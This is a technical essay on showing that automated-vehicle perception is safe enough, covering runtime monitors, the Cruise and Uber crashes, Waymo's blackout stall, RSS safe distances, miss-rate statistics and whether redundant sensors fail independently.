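*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) tested two monitors on a full-size Volkswagen ID.3. One compares the objects that different AI models detect near the car and reacts if the models disagree. The other detects scenes unlike those in the training data. When it detects one, the system is designed to switch to a simpler detection method that groups lidar points and matches each group with a fixed shape, such as a rectangle for a vehicle or a cylinder for a pedestrian.

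For the first test, in a car park, the team stuck a poster of a car on a box and put the box on the road. The camera model classified it as a truck, the lidar model did not recognise a vehicle, and the monitor triggered an emergency stop. The design relies on a majority of models, but this car had only two, so the monitor could detect the disagreement but not tell which model was right. Stopping was sensible here because the box was a real obstacle. On a motorway, a car that stopped after every disagreement would endanger the traffic behind.

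In the other test, a person lay on the road. The training data had not included anyone in that position, so the monitor flagged the scene and stopped the car. After the team retrained the perception model with the recording, the monitor accepted the same scene and did not stop the car. This is an improvement only if the car's normal planner then stops for the person, which the published results do not show. Recognising a scene after training on it is also weak evidence of how the system would handle other unusual postures.

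The tests produced no error rates, and the team did not test the switch to the simpler path. That path may have trouble with this case, since a person lying down does not look much like an upright cylinder. A developer could cite the experiment to show that both monitors run on a real car, but would need far more data to claim that they make it safer.

### Cruise: a stop that became a second accident

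On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her and stopped. It then moved again to pull over, dragging her about 6 m while she was trapped underneath (Fortune, 2024). She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the cause. Before the first impact, the taxi had correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the other car, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. It then misclassified its own collision with her as a side impact. It was programmed to pull over to the outermost lane after a side impact, but would have made an emergency stop if it had classified the collision correctly. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*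 lists three errors from Exponent's report: the taxi failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the vehicle had hit her, and was wrong about its own position.

Exponent's analysis was part of a report by a law firm whose clients include Cruise and General Motors (Smith, 2024). This is a reason to be cautious about the report's account of the companies' conduct, but less so about its technical findings, which reflect badly on the product. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. According to Cruise, the regulator's reasons included the company's failure to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash.

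It was a mistake to let the taxi start moving again based on a single, doubtful classification. Pulling over after a minor collision is normally good practice, but the taxi had already stopped, and staying there would have done little more than block a lane. A safety case should therefore treat each stopping manoeuvre as itself a source of hazards, including the risk to a person under or against the car. After any collision, the car should stay where it is until separate evidence, such as a camera view of the underbody or confirmation from a person at the scene, shows that it can move without hurting someone.

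### When a whole fleet stops

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions and added to the congestion, and the company suspended its service. Waymo later said that its cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they had crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests to remote staff for confirmation first, and so many requests arrived at once that the replies were delayed.

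In remote assistance, staff answer a car's questions or suggest a route while the car continues to drive. In the Connected Dependability Cage, a remote operator instead takes over control and responsibility for safety when the car cannot resolve a problem. The operator can change the driving mode, order an emergency stop, steer from a distance or send someone to the scene. A developer who relies on remote staff has to include them and their connection to the car in the safety case, like any other backup.

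Remote staff can quickly be overwhelmed when many cars need help at once. In an invented example, a fleet of 800 cars has 50 remote staff, who each take 30 seconds to answer a question, so together they can answer 100 a minute. On a normal day, each car asks one question an hour, which keeps about seven staff busy. In a blackout, each car drives for four minutes before it reaches a dark junction and asks for help. The staff can answer each car only once every eight minutes, so each car spends four of those minutes waiting, and about 400 cars are standing at junctions at any moment. If an overloaded mobile network doubles the time per question, the number rises to 600.

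Hiring more staff would help, but having the cars request confirmation less often would be cheaper. If they needed it at only one dark junction in ten, the 50 people could easily keep up. Waymo responded similarly, saying it would give its cars information about power outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. The developer then has to show that the cars can cross safely without confirmation, using their own perception and planning where they had relied on remote staff.

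Failure rates for a single car do not reveal this kind of risk. Suppose each of the 800 cars gets stuck once in 10,000 hours of operation. If the cars get stuck independently, the city has one stranded car about every 12 hours, and a recovery crew can deal with it. If a shared cause strands them all, the rate per car is the same, but 800 cars block the streets at once, about every 14 months of continuous operation. The cause could be a blackout, a network failure, a map error or a faulty software update. For each cause, the safety case needs an estimate of how many cars would stop, where they would stop and how long it would take to clear them.

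The safety case must also cover what a car does when nobody answers its request for help. A blackout can disable the mobile network just when the cars need it most. Waiting at the junction is the easiest rule to program, but it could leave cars stuck there until the network returns. A car could instead finish crossing, turn into a quiet street and park, if it can do this using only its own sensors and a stored map. Developers can test this by cutting the connection to many cars at once, first in simulation and then on a closed site.

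A risk calculation can easily omit the harm a stationary taxi causes by delaying an ambulance. BMW's formula, for example, multiplies by the probability of a collision, so it would put the risk to the patient at zero. The developer needs a separate limit for such delays, and evidence that a waiting car can still move aside for an emergency vehicle. Firefighters also need a way to move a stranded car that works even when both the company and the network are unavailable.

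## Showing that imperfect sensing is good enough

Backup channels and emergency stops only help if the sensors detect the danger in time. To show that the sensors do this reliably enough, the developer has to work out which missed or false detections could cause a crash and how often they occur.

### Why a benchmark score is not a safety claim

Researchers usually compare detectors by counting how many objects each one finds in a public collection of labelled images or lidar scans. Knowing that a detector finds 95% of the vehicles in such a collection is little help in predicting how often a car that relies on the detector will crash.

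The score counts every miss equally, whether the vehicle is parked in a side street 80 m away or standing 15 m ahead in the car's lane. It also does not show how the misses are spread over time. If the detector processes ten images a second and misses each vehicle in a random 5% of them, the gaps are short and the tracking software can bridge them. If it instead detects 95 of every 100 vehicles in all images and the other five in none, the score is the same, but the car fails to react to one stopped vehicle in 20. A high score can also include poor performance in certain conditions. A detector that finds 99% of vehicles in ordinary daylight but only 60% against a low sun still scores 95% if a tenth of the images contain a low sun.

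### Errors that change what the car does

*MTBF Model for AVs* defines a perception error as safety-relevant if it changes the safety decision of the car's planning software, so that the car makes an unnecessary emergency manoeuvre or fails to make a necessary one. Measurement errors can also change this decision. If the system places a vehicle too far away, the situation looks safer than it is, as it does when the system misses a vehicle entirely. If it places the vehicle too close, the car may brake needlessly, as it would for an object that isn't there.

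Ghosts were the smaller problem in the paper's motorway example. At 130 km/h, a false alarm that made the car brake hard for one second could cause a severe or fatal collision only if the vehicle behind was following at less than 20 m. NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, also cited a low demonstrated hazard from needless braking when it closed a four-year investigation covering 695,000 Teslas, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). But those cars had drivers who could override the braking with the accelerator, so the finding does not directly apply to a driverless car.

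### The safe distance and what it assumes

To tell whether an error changed a decision, engineers need a rule for when the car has to brake. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Mobileye published in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, has such a rule for a car that follows another vehicle. The minimum safe distance is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max),

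or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r is the speed of the rear car, v_f the speed of the front vehicle and ρ the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car may still accelerate, at a rate of up to a. It then brakes at b_min or harder, while the front vehicle brakes at b_max at most.

Suppose a car is approaching a stationary vehicle at 15 m/s, or 54 km/h. It responds within 0.5 seconds, accelerates by at most 2 m/s² and brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The safe distance is

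15 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² + 16² / (2 × 4) = 39.75 m.

Now suppose the perception system overestimates the distance to the vehicle ahead by 5 m. When that vehicle is 80 m away, the system measures 85 m. Both distances are well above 40 m, so the error changes nothing. When the vehicle is 38 m away, the system measures 43 m, and the car carries on although it should already be responding. It responds only when the true distance is about 35 m. If it also accelerates during the response time and then brakes at only 4 m/s², it hits the vehicle at about 23 km/h.

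*MTBF Model for AVs* uses this comparison to count dangerous errors in recorded data. An error counts if

perceived distance > safe distance > real distance,

with an infinite perceived distance for a vehicle that the system misses altogether. The test is cautious, because an error that meets it need not end in a crash. If the car in the example held its speed during the response time and then braked at 7 m/s², it would stop 11 m short of the vehicle.

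The RSS paper proves that a car that follows the rule will never rear-end the vehicle ahead, provided that vehicle doesn't reverse or brake harder than b_max. The proof concerns driving decisions and assumes that the hardware and software, including perception, work without error. A developer therefore cannot use it as evidence that the car is safe when its sensors miss a vehicle.

The braking values are also open to dispute. If both cars are travelling at 15 m/s and the front car can brake at up to 8 m/s², the safe distance is 26 m. Assuming that the front car brakes at no more than 5 m/s² shortens this to 17 m, but puts the car behind at risk if the front car brakes harder than that. Assuming no limit on the front car's braking lengthens it to 40 m, and other drivers will keep cutting into the gap. The RSS paper argues that regulators should set these values, because they determine what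 a driver may reasonably assume about other people. IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard that builds on this work, lists the kinds of assumption to consider but does not set their values. Until someone does, two developers can both follow RSS and require quite different detection distances from their sensors.

### Counting the misses that lead to a crash

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to connect claims about crashes with a detector's test results. The method starts from a hazard and works out which sequence of misses could cause it, called a hazardous misperception pattern. The probability of a crash is the product of how often the situation occurs, how likely the pattern is in that situation, and how likely a crash is once the pattern has occurred.

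Salay and colleagues use the example of a car that approaches a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h, with a lidar detector that processes ten scans a second. The tracking software drops a vehicle only after nine missed scans in a row. They calculated that the car would then have to stop braking for about another half-second, or five scans, before a crash became unavoidable. For a crash to happen, the detector must therefore miss the vehicle at least 14 times during an approach that lasts up to 55 scans. They tested the detector on KITTI, a public set of recordings from Karlsruhe in Germany, and treated crowded scenes separately.

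| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all scenes | 96.5% | 3.5% |
| Test scans with a vehicle ahead | 1,479 | 67 |
| Scans in which the detector missed it | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit on the miss rate, at 99% confidence | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Resulting limit on the probability of 14 or more misses | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |

Crowded scenes are rare and the detector did slightly better in them, but they account for almost 90% of the estimated risk because 67 scans are too few to rule out a much higher miss rate. If further tests brought the limit for crowded scenes down to 6.7% as well, the total estimate would fall to about an eighth. An average score for the whole dataset would not have shown the engineers that they needed more data on crowded scenes.

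The final figure, 2.2 × 10⁻⁷, is the probability of a crash in any tenth of a second. An hour contains 36,000 such intervals, so the limit is about one crash every 126 hours. Salay and colleagues were deliberately cautious, assuming a stopped vehicle at every junction and a crash every time the pattern occurred. Even so, one detector of this quality is far from good enough by itself.

The calculation treats misses in successive scans as independent, which can understate the risk. Salay and colleagues consider this assumption appropriate for typical cars but not for unusual ones, which the detector may miss in every scan. If the detector never recognised 1 in 1,000 stopped vehicles, the miss rate would rise by only 0.1 percentage points, too little to notice in 1,500 scans. But these vehicles would cause a crash in 1 of every 1,000 approaches, ten times the calculated limit. A developer who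 uses this method needs to test the detector separately on unusual vehicles, using whole approaches instead of single scans.

### From misses to a collision rate

*MTBF Model for AVs* estimates the collision rate for a whole type of road by multiplying the rate of severe misses by the share of driving time in which a miss would lead to a collision. Using drone recordings of German motorways, the paper puts this share at about 20%. Human drivers there have an accident with severe or fatal injuries about once in 130,000 hours. To match them, an automated car could have at most one severe miss every 26,000 hours.

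The paper then applies the model to a lidar detector of the same type that Salay and colleagues used. In 1.4 hours of recordings, the detector had three severe misses, which lasted 17 frames in total. The paper counts each frame as a separate error, which gives one severe collision every 0.4 hours. Counting three misses instead would give one every 2.3 hours. The paper acknowledges that it does not model how long errors last, and here the choice between counting frames and counting misses changes the result almost sixfold.

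BMW's 2025 framework avoids much of this problem by measuring distance instead of counting missed frames. For the partly blocked lane, Werling and colleagues record the distance at which each channel first locates the critical corner of the stopped vehicle accurately enough. Late detection then doesn't count as a complete failure, since the car may still stop in time or at least hit the vehicle more slowly. They estimate complete failures separately because those cause collisions at full speed.

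They also fit a statistical model that predicts the detection distance from conditions such as the car's speed and the angle of the stopped vehicle. In their example, these conditions explain about half of the variation, and they add the rest to the risk simulation as random noise. This improves on a single miss rate but takes more work, because the developers need a new model for every hazard in which detection behaves differently.

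### Finding the conditions that cause misses

ISO 21448 uses the term "triggering conditions" for circumstances, such as glare or rain, that turn a weakness in the system into dangerous behaviour. Developers usually begin with a list from engineers who know how each sensor works. To make the list more complete, Salay and colleagues suggest CV-HAZOP, which goes through a computer vision system step by step and uses guide words to identify what could disturb each step. For the light that reaches a camera, for example, "more" suggests glare and "less" suggests darkness. The developers then remove conditions that cannot occur in the operational design domain and estimate how common the others are, using sources such as weather service figures for rain and sunlight and sales statistics for vehicle colours and shapes.

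One condition can affect several parts of the car. Rain, for example, impairs both the sensors and the brakes, so short detection distances tend to coincide with long stopping distances. Werling and colleagues warn that developers who model the two distances separately may underestimate the risk.

Engineers can also design a response to a condition they know about. Patel and colleagues describe one approach for fog, in which the car recognises poor visibility and adjusts the filter that estimates its position.

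Odd objects are harder to list in advance. Few engineers would think of a mattress standing upright or a boat on a trailer with no lights. Developers can search fleet recordings for moments when one sensor detected something that another missed, or when a human driver braked but the system would not have. This search won't reveal an object that every sensor missed and no driver reacted to, so finding nothing new is only weak evidence that the list is complete.

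### How 100 trials missed what 96 trials found

Once developers have a list of conditions, they need to test which ones matter. In an example from Werling and colleagues, a team studies how far away one sensor channel detects the vehicle in the partly blocked lane. The team chooses a low and a high value for each of four factors: the vehicle's sideways offset (0.5 or 1.5 m), its angle (0° or 30°), the automated car's speed (8 or 17 m/s) and rain (0 or 3 mm per hour).

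The team first changes one factor at a time. It sets all four to their low values, then raises each in turn while the other three stay low. Running each of the five combinations 20 times takes 100 trials. Offset and speed clearly affect the detection distance, while angle and rain seem not to. The team then tests all 16 combinations six times each, which takes 96 trials, and finds that angle matters too and that its effect depends on speed.

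Werling and colleagues generated the data for both experiments from a formula, which shows why the first one failed:

y = 3 + x₁ − 2x₂ + 3x₃ − 2x₂x₃ + random error

Here y is the detection distance, x₁ the offset, x₂ the angle and x₃ the speed. Each factor is −1 at its low value and +1 at its high value. Rain has no effect. At low speed, the two terms that contain the angle cancel out, because −2x₂ + 2x₂ = 0. At high speed they add up to −4x₂, so turning the vehicle from 0° to 30° reduces y by 8. The first experiment varied the angle only at low speed, so repeating it would never have revealed the angle's effect.

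The second experiment also produced confidence intervals about a third narrower. It used every trial to estimate every effect, so it compared 48 trials with 48 others instead of 20 with 20.

Because the data are artificial, the example doesn't show how a real sensor responds to angle. The method also has limits. Ten factors at two values each would require 1,024 combinations, so teams normally test a selection and assume that interactions between three or more factors are negligible. That is usually reasonable, but a rare accident may depend on such an interaction. Testing only two values can also miss a problem that occurs between them, such as glare when the sun is at a particular height.

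Test drives are expensive, so Werling and colleagues recommend storing the raw sensor data from each one. The team can then run new software on the recordings without repeating the drives.

### Driving more slowly and leaving more room

Engineers can also make the sensors' task easier. For a car that responds after 0.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s², the deceleration in BMW's example, the distance needed to stop for a stationary vehicle depends heavily on the car's speed.

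| Speed | Detection distance needed to stop | Result if the sensors detect the vehicle at 15 m |
|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 28 m | Hits it at 49 km/h |
| 50 km/h | 21 m | Hits it at 32 km/h |
| 40 km/h | 14 m | Stops just in time |
| 30 km/h | 9 m | Stops 6 m short |

A sensor that reliably detects vehicles at 15 m is dangerous at 60 km/h but just good enough at 40 km/h. In BMW's simulation of the blocked lane, risk likewise depended mostly on the car's initial speed, and more accurate braking would have made little difference.

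A longer gap helps when the vehicle ahead blocks the view. Suppose that vehicle swerves around a stopped one at the last moment. At 60 km/h with a one-second gap, the automated car is then about 22 m from the stopped vehicle, allowing 5 m for the length of the vehicle that swerved. Even with immediate detection, the car hits the stopped vehicle at about 34 km/h. With a 1.5-second gap, it has 30 m, just enough to stop.

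The car can also slow down only in poor conditions, so that passengers do not lose time on every trip. But then it has to recognise when its sensors are detecting objects later than usual, and the developer needs evidence that it does so reliably.

### Uber: detected but not understood

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had cameras, radar and lidar. According to a 2019 report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, the radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was then more than 100 m away and travelling at about 70 km/h, which left ample distance to stop.

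Uber's software classified the pedestrian first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later switched between classifications, including bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was moving steadily into the car's path. Uber had also not designed the software to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk.

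The system detected the danger of a collision 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in such cases, to avoid reacting to false alarms. The car was still travelling at about 63 km/h when it hit her. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed to below 30 km/h.

Uber had disabled the car's original emergency braking system while the automated system was driving, and relied on a person behind the wheel to intervene. That person had been looking at a mobile phone, and the NTSB named this failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment among the contributing factors.

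A benchmark that only checked whether the sensors had detected something at Herzberg's position would have counted most of those 5.6 seconds as a success. The wrong labels need not have been dangerous, since a car should avoid a bicycle as well as a pedestrian, but they became so because the software lost her movement history each time the label changed. A safety case therefore has to include measurements of how accurately the software predicts paths over whole encounters.

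The one-second wait was meant to solve a real problem. BMW's example also has a delay to filter out brief false detections, and Werling and colleagues consider it indispensable for preventing needless braking. But a vehicle at 70 km/h travels almost 20 m in one second. The developer has to include the distance travelled during the delay in the calculation and show that the sensors can still detect people early enough.

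### Driving with cameras alone

Uber's car had three kinds of sensor, so having more kinds does not guarantee safety. Tesla argues that extra kinds can even make a car less safe. In May 2021 it announced that it was removing the front radar from two of its models. Elon Musk, its chief executive, argues that when radar or lidar disagrees with the cameras, the software cannot determine which is right, and that this ambiguity adds risk. Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, said in a 2021 talk that a bridge over the road could register on radar as a stopped vehicle and make the car brake. Cameras are also cheap, and people drive mainly by sight.

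Karpathy's example shows that a poor radar can make a system worse if the software relies on it too heavily, but it is a weaker argument against radar in general. When two sensors disagree, at least one is wrong, and a car with only one kind of sensor would often have made the same error without any warning. The software can respond to a disagreement by slowing the car, or by taking a majority vote if the system has three channels, as in BMW's design.

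Lidar supplies its own light, so it works in the dark, and it measures distance directly. Radar measures speed directly and copes much better than a camera with fog, dust and glare. Both have weaknesses, but radar still works when a low sun blinds a camera. Musk seems to have accepted part of this. According to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), which relays Electrek's reporting, Musk wrote in private messages that vision with high-resolution radar would be better than vision alone, but that no good enough radar was available at the time.

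An American investigation into Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver assistance system, has made the dispute more concrete. FSD is a Level 2 system, so the driver must watch the road. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four crashes in reduced visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) dates the next stage, an engineering analysis, to 18 March 2026. This stage covers about 3.2 million vehicles and typically comes before a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

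The investigation focuses on the software meant to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver. According to Electrek, NHTSA found that the software failed to do so in common conditions such as sun glare and fog. The agency had received reports of nine incidents possibly linked to the problem, one of them fatal, and was examining six more crashes, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*. Tesla has updated the software, but CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes* reports that the update might have prevented only three of the nine incidents.

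In July 2026, NHTSA (2026) sent Tesla another request for information. 快科技 reports that the agency wants all records related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". The title is suggestive but doesn't prove anything by itself. The investigation was still open in early December 2026.

The nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles cast doubt on a claim that any camera-only safety case must make, that the car recognises when its cameras are no longer good enough. They do not show that camera-only cars crash more often, which would require figures for the distance driven in fog and glare and a comparison with similar cars that have radar. If a supervised car fails to recognise that its cameras are no longer good enough, it warns the driver late, whereas a driverless car carries on at full speed. A developer could exclude fog and glare from the operational design domain or have the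 car slow down, but in both cases the car must still recognise the conditions, and glare can begin within a second of leaving a tunnel.

The case for adding radar or lidar is therefore strong for cars that drive unsupervised at high speed in changing weather. It is weaker for a slow shuttle that operates only in good visibility, because it can stop within the distance its cameras cover reliably.

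### When there is no perception output to inspect

All the methods above require a record of what the system detected and where. An end-to-end model is a single neural network that turns sensor data directly into a path or driving commands, and it doesn't have to produce such a record. Tesla has described FSD as end-to-end since version 12, released in 2024.

If a system does not output a perceived distance, engineers have nothing to compare with the real distance and the RSS safe distance. They also have trouble finding out why a car braked too late for a stopped vehicle. The network may have failed to detect the vehicle, misjudged its speed or learned to brake late from human drivers. The NTSB could reconstruct how Uber's software kept reclassifying Herzberg because the software had recorded each classification. With an end-to-end model, investigators might have only the camera images and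 millions of internal values that nobody can readily interpret.

Engineers can still measure behaviour. For example, they could repeat the 16 combinations from BMW's example and record where the car starts to brake instead of where it detects the vehicle. This has the advantage of testing perception and planning together, but the results are harder to reuse. A braking point supports only a claim about braking at that speed, whereas a detection distance can also support claims about steering around the vehicle and driving at other speeds. Retraining the network could also change any part of its behaviour, so the team would have to repeat many more tests after each update.

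Some developers train an end-to-end model to also list the objects around the car. The list helps engineers find faults, but the network may plan its path from other internal information, so a pedestrian can appear in the list without influencing the path. Engineers can check for this by removing the pedestrian from the recorded images and seeing whether both the list and the path change, though they would have to repeat the test in many different scenes.

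A more dependable solution is to add a separate detector that can trigger the brakes when the model's path leads towards an obstacle. Engineers can measure how often this detector misses an obstacle, under which conditions and for how long, and use the results in the safety case. They then have to show that the detector is good enough to prevent a collision when the end-to-end model fails, including in the glare or fog that may have caused the failure.

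## When redundant sensors can be counted as independent

A backup detector only helps if it detects obstacles that the main system misses. When developers combine several sensors, the usual calculation of how much testing they need assumes that the sensors miss objects independently. Under that assumption, a few thousand tests can support a very low failure rate, but the same tests can make a dangerous car look safe if the misses aren't independent.

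### From test results to the failure rate of a vote

In BMW's example, the three channels missed the partly blocking vehicle 0, 1 and 2 times in 1,000 re-enactments. Dividing misses by tests would give the first channel a miss rate of zero, which nobody should believe after 1,000 tests. Werling and colleagues use a Bayesian estimate instead. They start by treating every miss rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, update this with the test results, and take the average of the rates that remain plausible:

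(number of misses + 1) / (number of tests + 2).

This gives 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. With no tests, the estimate would be 1/2, so a developer can get a low figure only by testing.

The car fails to brake if at least two channels miss the vehicle. For independent channels with miss rates p₁, p₂ and p₃, the probability of this is

p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃.

Each of the first three terms is the probability that a particular pair of channels both miss. All three include the case in which every channel misses, so the last term subtracts the two extra counts. The result is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, about 20 times the limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷.

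If we used the BMW paper's misprinted estimates, which are ten times too low, the vote would have a failure probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ and would seem to meet the limit comfortably.

### How much testing independence saves

If all three channels have the same miss rate q, the vote fails with probability of about 3q². To meet the limit, q can be at most about 4.1 × 10⁻⁴, and the Bayesian estimate reaches that level after about 2,450 tests in which no channel misses. Engineers who tested only whether the whole system braked would need about two million tests without a failure. Since one re-enactment tests all three channels at once, assuming independence reduces the number of tests by a factor of about 800.

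At the miss rates in BMW's example, each channel would probably miss the vehicle several times in 2,450 tests and fail, and the engineers would have to improve the detectors before testing again. The estimate is an average, not an upper limit, so to be 95% confident that one channel's miss rate is below 4.1 × 10⁻⁴, they would need about 7,300 tests without a miss.

The reduction in test distance is even larger for a claim about all driving. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving?*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) start from one death per 250 million km on German roads. In their most favourable case, perception errors are allowed to cause a twentieth as many deaths. Showing this directly with 95% confidence would take 15 billion km without a fatal accident. If the car had two independent subsystems, and either could detect other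 road users alone, each would need only about 260,000 km of testing under their formula.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, the Mobileye paper that introduced RSS, allows for some dependence. It defines a number c such that, for any two subsystems,

P(both miss) ≤ c × P(first misses) × P(second misses).

Independent subsystems have c = 1, while c = 10 allows a pair to miss together ten times as often as independent subsystems would. If each of three subsystems misses with probability at most p, a majority misses with probability at most 3cp², because there are three possible pairs. The bound doubles to 6cp² if ghosts also count as failures.

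The paper's target is 10⁻⁹ safety-critical errors per hour. Counting only misses and treating each hour as one trial, the bound gives these requirements:

| c | Highest permitted miss rate per subsystem | Hours per miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ per hour | 55,000 |
| 10 | 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour | 170,000 |
| 100 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour | 550,000 |

The paper therefore puts the data requirement on the order of 10⁵ hours instead of 10⁹. The requirement grows only with the square root of c, so moderate dependence seems manageable. But the developer has to know c, and the paper gives no measured value for it.

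### A few shared misses

Suppose three channels decide by majority vote, each channel misses 2 in 1,000 vehicles, and 1% of those misses happen in all three channels at once because of a common cause. The shared misses alone make the vote fail in 20 of every million encounters, while independent misses would make it fail in only 12.

The beta-factor model from reliability engineering treats a fraction β of each channel's misses as shared by all channels. If each channel has a miss rate of p, a two-out-of-three vote fails with a probability of about βp + 3(1 − β)²p².

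| Shared fraction of misses | Each channel misses 2 in 1,000 | Each channel misses 2 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.1% | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1% | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10% | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

Making every channel ten times better makes the vote a hundred times better if the channels are independent, but only about ten times better if they share 10% of their misses. Even the better channels meet the limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷ only if they share very few of their misses.

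In the model, c also changes as the sensors improve, so a developer can't measure it once and keep using it. With a miss rate of 2 in 1,000 and 1% shared misses, c is about 6. If engineers then eliminate 90% of the separate misses but none of the shared ones, c rises to more than 400. The car is now safer, but a calculation that still used c = 6 would greatly overstate its safety.

Tests large enough to measure each channel's miss rate are usually too small to detect shared misses. In this example, a shared miss happens once in 50,000 encounters, so 1,000 re-enactments have only a 2% chance of including one. Showing by direct testing that joint misses stay below 5 × 10⁻⁷ would take the two million encounters that redundancy was meant to avoid.

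The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that redundant programs fail independently at very high levels of reliability, and that subjective arguments are too weak to make independence an axiom. Unlike two programs with the same input, a camera and a radar receive different signals. But the developer still has to explain why they would not both miss the same object, because test results alone cannot settle the question.

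### What several channels can have in common

The stationary vehicle in the blocked lane is a common cause of failure for radar and lidar, because both have trouble detecting stationary objects. In a two-out-of-three vote, if both missed the vehicle, they would outvote a camera that had correctly detected it. Werling and colleagues therefore measure miss rates specifically for stationary vehicles. An average over all traffic would hide the problem, because most vehicles on a motorway are moving.

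In BMW's simulation, all three channels detect the obstacle at a shorter distance when the car is faster, because the car travels further during the delay used to filter out false detections. Using sensors with different physics doesn't remove this delay, since all three channels have it.

A common cause can also affect both the sensors and other parts of the car. Rain, for example, can delay detection and weaken braking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that late detection and poor braking each affect 1% of encounters. If they were independent, they would coincide once in 10,000 encounters. If both occur only in rain, it rains during 5% of encounters, and they are otherwise independent, they coincide once in 500. Excluding rain from the operational design domain, as BMW's example does, removes this link as long as the car reliably recognises rain.

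Emergency measures can fail for the same reason as the function they protect. In another of BMW's examples, the car detects that it can no longer steer properly and tries to stop. If a slippery road caused the steering problem, the brakes will work poorly too.

The RSS paper argues that different sensors tend to make opposite errors. Radar works well in bad weather but may react to irrelevant metal objects, which are unlikely to cause errors in a camera. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but the camera may miss a real object while the lidar detects a ghost, an object that isn't there, because droplets reflect its light. Misses and ghosts have separate bounds, so the paper considers it reasonable to treat the sensors as approximately independent even in fog.

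This argument is sensible for the cases it covers, but they don't include the stationary vehicle in BMW's example, which radar and lidar can both miss, or problems outside the sensors. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that frozen or delayed data can corrupt the combined picture before the software compares the sensors. A calibration fault can shift the positions of objects while each sensor still appears healthy. If all three channels use the same clock or the same estimate of the car's position, an error in either can affect all three.

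Counting sensors can also be misleading because they don't all cover the same area. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends judging redundancy by the capabilities and failure conditions it covers. A car with a camera, radar and lidar facing forwards might have only a camera covering part of one side. If that camera failed, no other sensor could detect a motorcyclist there.

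### Mobileye's two subsystems

Mobileye bases its sensor design on two independent subsystems. Its *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes two groups of test cars, one driving with only cameras and the other with only radar and lidar. Each subsystem builds its own complete model of the surroundings. In the finished car, the camera subsystem is primary and the radar-lidar subsystem is the backup. Many other developers merge the data from all sensors into one model, so an error in that model has no independent check.

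Having each subsystem drive a car by itself is a demanding test. It shows that neither depends on the other for basic tasks such as finding the lane or measuring distance. Grouping radar with lidar also helps because their shared difficulty with stationary objects then affects only one subsystem.

Good performance by each subsystem alone does not show that they fail independently, since two subsystems can each drive a car well and still miss the same unusual vehicle. Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, compares the design to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely both are to crash at once. The phones' software would probably fail for unrelated reasons, but the two subsystems are on the same car and have to detect the same pedestrian in the same weather, so a single condition could make both fail.

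Mobileye's current safety page gives the probability of missing a critical object as the product of the two subsystems' miss probabilities, which is correct only if the misses are independent. Mobileye states this condition elsewhere, including in the theorem for its primary/guardian/fallback design, but it also uses the product to justify much less testing. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* says that tens of thousands of hours of validation data would be enough, compared with hundreds of millions for a system that merges its sensor data early. The 2020 article gives the figure for the early-merging system as millions of hours.

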